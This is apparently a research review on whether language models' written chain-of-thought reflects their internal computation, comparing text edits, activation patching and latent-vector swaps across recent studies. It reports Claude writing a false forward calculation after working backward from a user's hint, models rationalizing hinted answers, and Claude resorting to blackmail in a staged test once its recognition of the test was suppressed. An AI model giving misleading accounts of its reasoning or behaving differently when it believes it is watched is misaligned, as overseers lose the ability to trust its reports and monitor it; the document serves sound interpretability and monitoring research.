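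The program was still in the prompt, and a large model can probably work out what a short program does without the trace. A model that ignores the edited trace also gives the program's correct output, so it is hard to call this a failure. But a preference for correct answers cannot fully explain the results, because models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, although the steps that needed correcting may have come from harder problems. When the models could pass their written steps to an external tool that applied the rule, most of the inconsistency disappeared.

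### When the model repairs the edit

Models trained to reason at length often recover from a bad step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine of them on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They inserted material such as a wrong step, an invented fact or random characters at five points in each chain of thought, and had the same model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. They often expressed doubt as they recovered, with words such as "wait", and some insertions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

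A model that writes "wait" after a false step has evidently processed that step, so its unchanged answer is not evidence that it ignores what it writes. Written reasoning also tends to be repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after an edit to one important step, a model can still recover the right answer from the other steps.

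In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that editing a model's written reasoning changes the mechanism the edit is supposed to measure. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed written format. For 111 + 435, the partial sums are 511, 541 and 546. When 511 is changed to 611, a model that uses the written value should give 641 next. GPT-OSS-20B followed such changes 39.3% of the time on average across the steps tested. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

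Kang and colleagues first take this to mean that in at least half of the cases the model had reached its answer independently of the written working, although it could also have recalculated the sum after the edit, because the original numbers were still in the prompt. When the researchers let the model continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of a hand-labelled sample of 60 continuations and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In the rest, it got back to the right answer without mentioning the error. After one edit, for example, it wrote that 252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325.

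They then made the same kind of change inside the network, one layer at a time. For the second partial sum, the altered number mostly carried through when they inserted it at layers 5 to 19, but not at earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies in the text, so a change made after that point goes undetected. If so, the model may rely on its written steps more in ordinary use than text edits suggest.

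### Patching the activations at a written step

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares the two methods directly by applying both to the same written steps. The prompts listed facts about entities with invented names, and the model had to link two to six of them to answer a question, writing down each intermediate entity. For each step, the researchers prepared a second prompt in which one altered fact led to a different entity at that step, and therefore to a known new answer. They then either replaced the entity's name in the text or left the text alone and patched in the activations from the place where the model named the new entity in the second run.

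| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Replacing the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patching the written step at layer 8 of 36 | 76.9% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patching at a random position | 11.3% |

Of the steps Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested both ways, 111 responded only to the text edit and 14 only to the patch. They conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on written steps.

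The gap of about 11 points may instead reflect what the patch missed. The patch changed one layer and left the original name in the text, so later tokens could still pick up the old name from the layers below, whereas a text edit changes every layer at once. The researchers treat the 83% for the prompt fact as the most that patching could achieve, and the text edit exceeded it.

The difference between models is harder to explain this way. In Qwen3-4B, patches succeeded 75 to 79% of the time however many facts the question linked. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, their success rate fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six. Text edits succeeded 9 to 19 points more often than patches across that range, so text edits also became less effective on long questions. The smaller model apparently depended less on its written steps as the problems got harder.

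### Steps written after the answer is settled

A written step may have no effect because the model already has its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens at the end of each written step to estimate when a model reaches its answer. They counted a model as committed when the lens gave the right answer a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps.

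In 58% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing out deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. So on these problems, much of the written reasoning seems to have been unnecessary for reaching the answer.

Agreement ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and the task, so the figure of 61.9% is less informative than it looks. A probability of 0.3 is also a low threshold for a question with two possible answers, although Li and colleagues got similar results with thresholds up to 0.5. The measure concerns only timing, and a model that settles on its answer early may still describe accurately how it got there.

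### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of a written step that misdescribes the internal one. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and their prompt said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 5 × 0.8 = 4.

Claude could not have computed that cosine without a calculator, and 0.8 is wrong. (The true value is about 0.76 in radians or 0.92 in degrees.) The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backward from the user's answer of 4, using the multiplication by 5 that was still to come to find a cosine that would lead to 4. Its written reasoning presents the calculation as running forward from the cosine to the answer.

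A reader commenting on Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* compares this to the rhyming couplets, where the model picks the last word and then writes a line that leads up to it. The internal process is similar, but a poem isn't presented as an account of how it was written.

Editing the written working could easily miss the problem. If a researcher replaced 0.8 with 0.6, Claude might well multiply by 5 and answer 3. That would show that the answer depends on the written cosine, but not that Claude calculated the cosine. An internal swap could test this more directly. If replacing the representation of the user's hint, 4, with that of 3 changed the written cosine to 0.6, that would show that the cosine depends on the hint.

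Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the same behavior in multiple-choice questions with a hint that favors one option. They trained probes on the model's residual stream that could predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would rationalize the hinted answer. This shows that the information is present before the written reasoning begins, but not that the model uses it.

Many studies of hints check only whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A network does many things in parallel, and any readable account has to leave something out. This reasonably defends a chain of thought that omits a hint but is otherwise accurate. It doesn't defend the cosine example, where the text describes a calculation that never took place.

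Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint. In tests of recent models, *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* found that every Claude model scored as more faithful when the hint it had followed was wrong. Outside researchers can see only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, so the scores partly reflect what the summary left out. They also cannot test these models by editing the reasoning, because the developer does not release the full text.

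### Reporting a concept and reasoning with it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides evidence that the representations a model uses to reason about something, such as a spider, overlap with those it uses to talk about it. If they were unrelated, there would be little reason to expect the model's explanations to match its reasoning.

The team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", the J-lens listed that word. When the team swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", Claude named rugby instead. They repeated this across fourteen categories, using replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap put the replacement in the top five on 88% of trials.

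Swapping only a concept's J-space component succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, although the J-space component held only 6 to 7% of the variance here. The remainder's effect disappeared when the team held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values.

These results alone are unsurprising, because the lens was built from effects on the output. But the same kind of direction also mattered for the unspoken intermediate concepts in two-hop questions, so a concept Claude uses in such reasoning is often in a form it could also report.

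In the naming task, Claude's report is also its next word, so the swap may have changed what Claude was about to say rather than a choice it had made earlier. Another experiment partly avoids this problem. The team told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the "lightning" direction throughout the user's message. Claude reported lightning when it had to say what it had detected, but did not insert the word earlier in its reply. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found that swaps had a weak but positive effect on such reports in Qwen 3.6 27B.

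A model may be able to report the result of a step but not how it got that result. In the arithmetic problem, for example, J-lens swaps exposed the intermediate 21 but not the addition of 4 and 17 that produced it. Claude might therefore be able to report the 21 but have no access to the method it used, and describe the textbook method instead.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that human introspection is real but largely restricted to slow computations done one step at a time, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect the same of Claude, citing the earlier finding that Claude's explanation of how it did an addition had little to do with how it actually did it. They say that nobody has sufficiently documented this yet.

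### Mathematics with and without written steps

When a model writes down an intermediate result, it no longer has to carry that result internally. The Anthropic team tested this by again deleting the most active J-lens directions, this time while Claude solved GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The deletion hurt performance far more when Claude had to answer directly than when it could write out its working.

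Because the deletion spares the most likely next words, Claude could usually still write an intermediate number and read it from the text in later steps. This is good evidence that writing out the steps can do a job that the J-space otherwise does. The written steps may still poorly describe what happens between them, as the cosine case shows.

In 2025, Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved internal features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. Moving a small set of these features made the right answer to GSM8K problems significantly more likely in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The larger model's activations apparently held useful information when it reasoned in writing, but a higher probability for the answer doesn't show which step the features represented.

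In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that hard problems push models to write down intermediate results, because a single pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps. This makes the written reasoning useful for monitoring a model. As models become able to do more in a single pass, they may write down less of their reasoning.

### Changing a thought or preventing a word

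Swaps and deletions are harder to interpret when the model then writes several sentences. In one experiment, the Anthropic team suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude responded to a staged scenario in which it could blackmail someone. Claude then sometimes misbehaved, which it had not done before. The team interprets this to mean that Claude had held back because it recognized the scenario as a test.

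Nanda's "boring hypothesis" is that suppressing the direction for "fake" simply stops Claude from writing the word. If Claude doesn't write that the scenario looks fake, the rest of its response cannot build on that sentence, so its behavior may change even if the edit had no other effect on its reasoning. He still expects some real effect, since Claude never resorted to blackmail in the unedited runs, including those where it did not mention a test. A useful control would be to block the words from the output without changing any activations and see whether Claude misbehaves as often.

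The same uncertainty applies to *VERS* (2026), which edits a model's internal state through words. One network describes the state, the researcher edits the description, and another network converts the change back into a vector. A single edit towards doubt before an ordinary paragraph raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. With a random vector of the same length, the share was 6.5%. An edit towards continuing, made just before the model would have written "Wait", lowered the share opening with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%.

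These edits control how the next paragraph begins. But the experimenters detected doubt by looking for words that express it, so an edit that only made "Wait" more or less likely would score just as well. The evidence would be stronger if the model went on to check its work and found an error that it missed without the edit.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning without writing it down. Before answering, they produce a series of vectors, feeding each one back in as input for the next. This leaves no text to edit and no description that could be wrong, but researchers can still swap the vectors.

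Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer model that produces six such vectors between an opening and a closing marker. From three inputs, it had to compute

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 and s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 16. For 2, 7 and 5, s₂ is 15 and the answer is 26. Because the last input is the same, moving s₂ from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 16 to 26.

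Liang and Pan made this swap one position at a time. In a separate test without swaps, on problems the model normally solved, they blocked the answer's access to the markers and all but one of the vectors.

| Position | Swap gives the source's answer | Correct answers when only this position is available |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| First vector | 80.1% | 87% |
| Second vector | 71.5% | 97% |
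| Fifth vector | 0.5% | 47% |
| Sixth vector | 0% | 28% |

The predicted answer is also the source's own answer, so the swap might have moved a finished answer instead of s₂. Another test makes this unlikely. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input, restoring the vectors from a correct run never repaired the answer, but restoring the activation at the answer position did. The vectors therefore don't seem to contain the last input, and the model cannot have computed the answer in them without it.

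Liang and Pan conclude that s₂ drives the computation early on and that the late vectors are no longer the main route to the answer. The second column of figures suggests that redundancy explains much of this. The late vectors still hold a partly usable copy of s₂, but after a swap at the fifth vector, the model can still read the old value from the first four when it answers. The model can get almost nothing directly from the opening marker when it answers, but the later vectors depend on the marker, so they presumably inherit the new value after a swap there.

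On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediates were readable in the vectors, so the model does not seem to work through the whole chain. Using 50 as the modulus makes it easier to skip early steps, because some operations discard much of the earlier result. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders. When Liang and Pan used a prime modulus, which avoids this loss, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediates on long problems were no longer readable.

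*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a broader swap, which moves the whole series of vectors from one problem into another to see whether the second problem's answer shifts towards the first's. This could carry over a finished answer along with the steps, so it is weaker evidence about any single step.

Nanda expects tools like the J-lens to be particularly valuable for such models, since there is no written reasoning to monitor. But he warns that the tools may stop working, because with enough training the vectors may drift away from the directions that correspond to words. A researcher would then have no obvious way to find "spider" in them.
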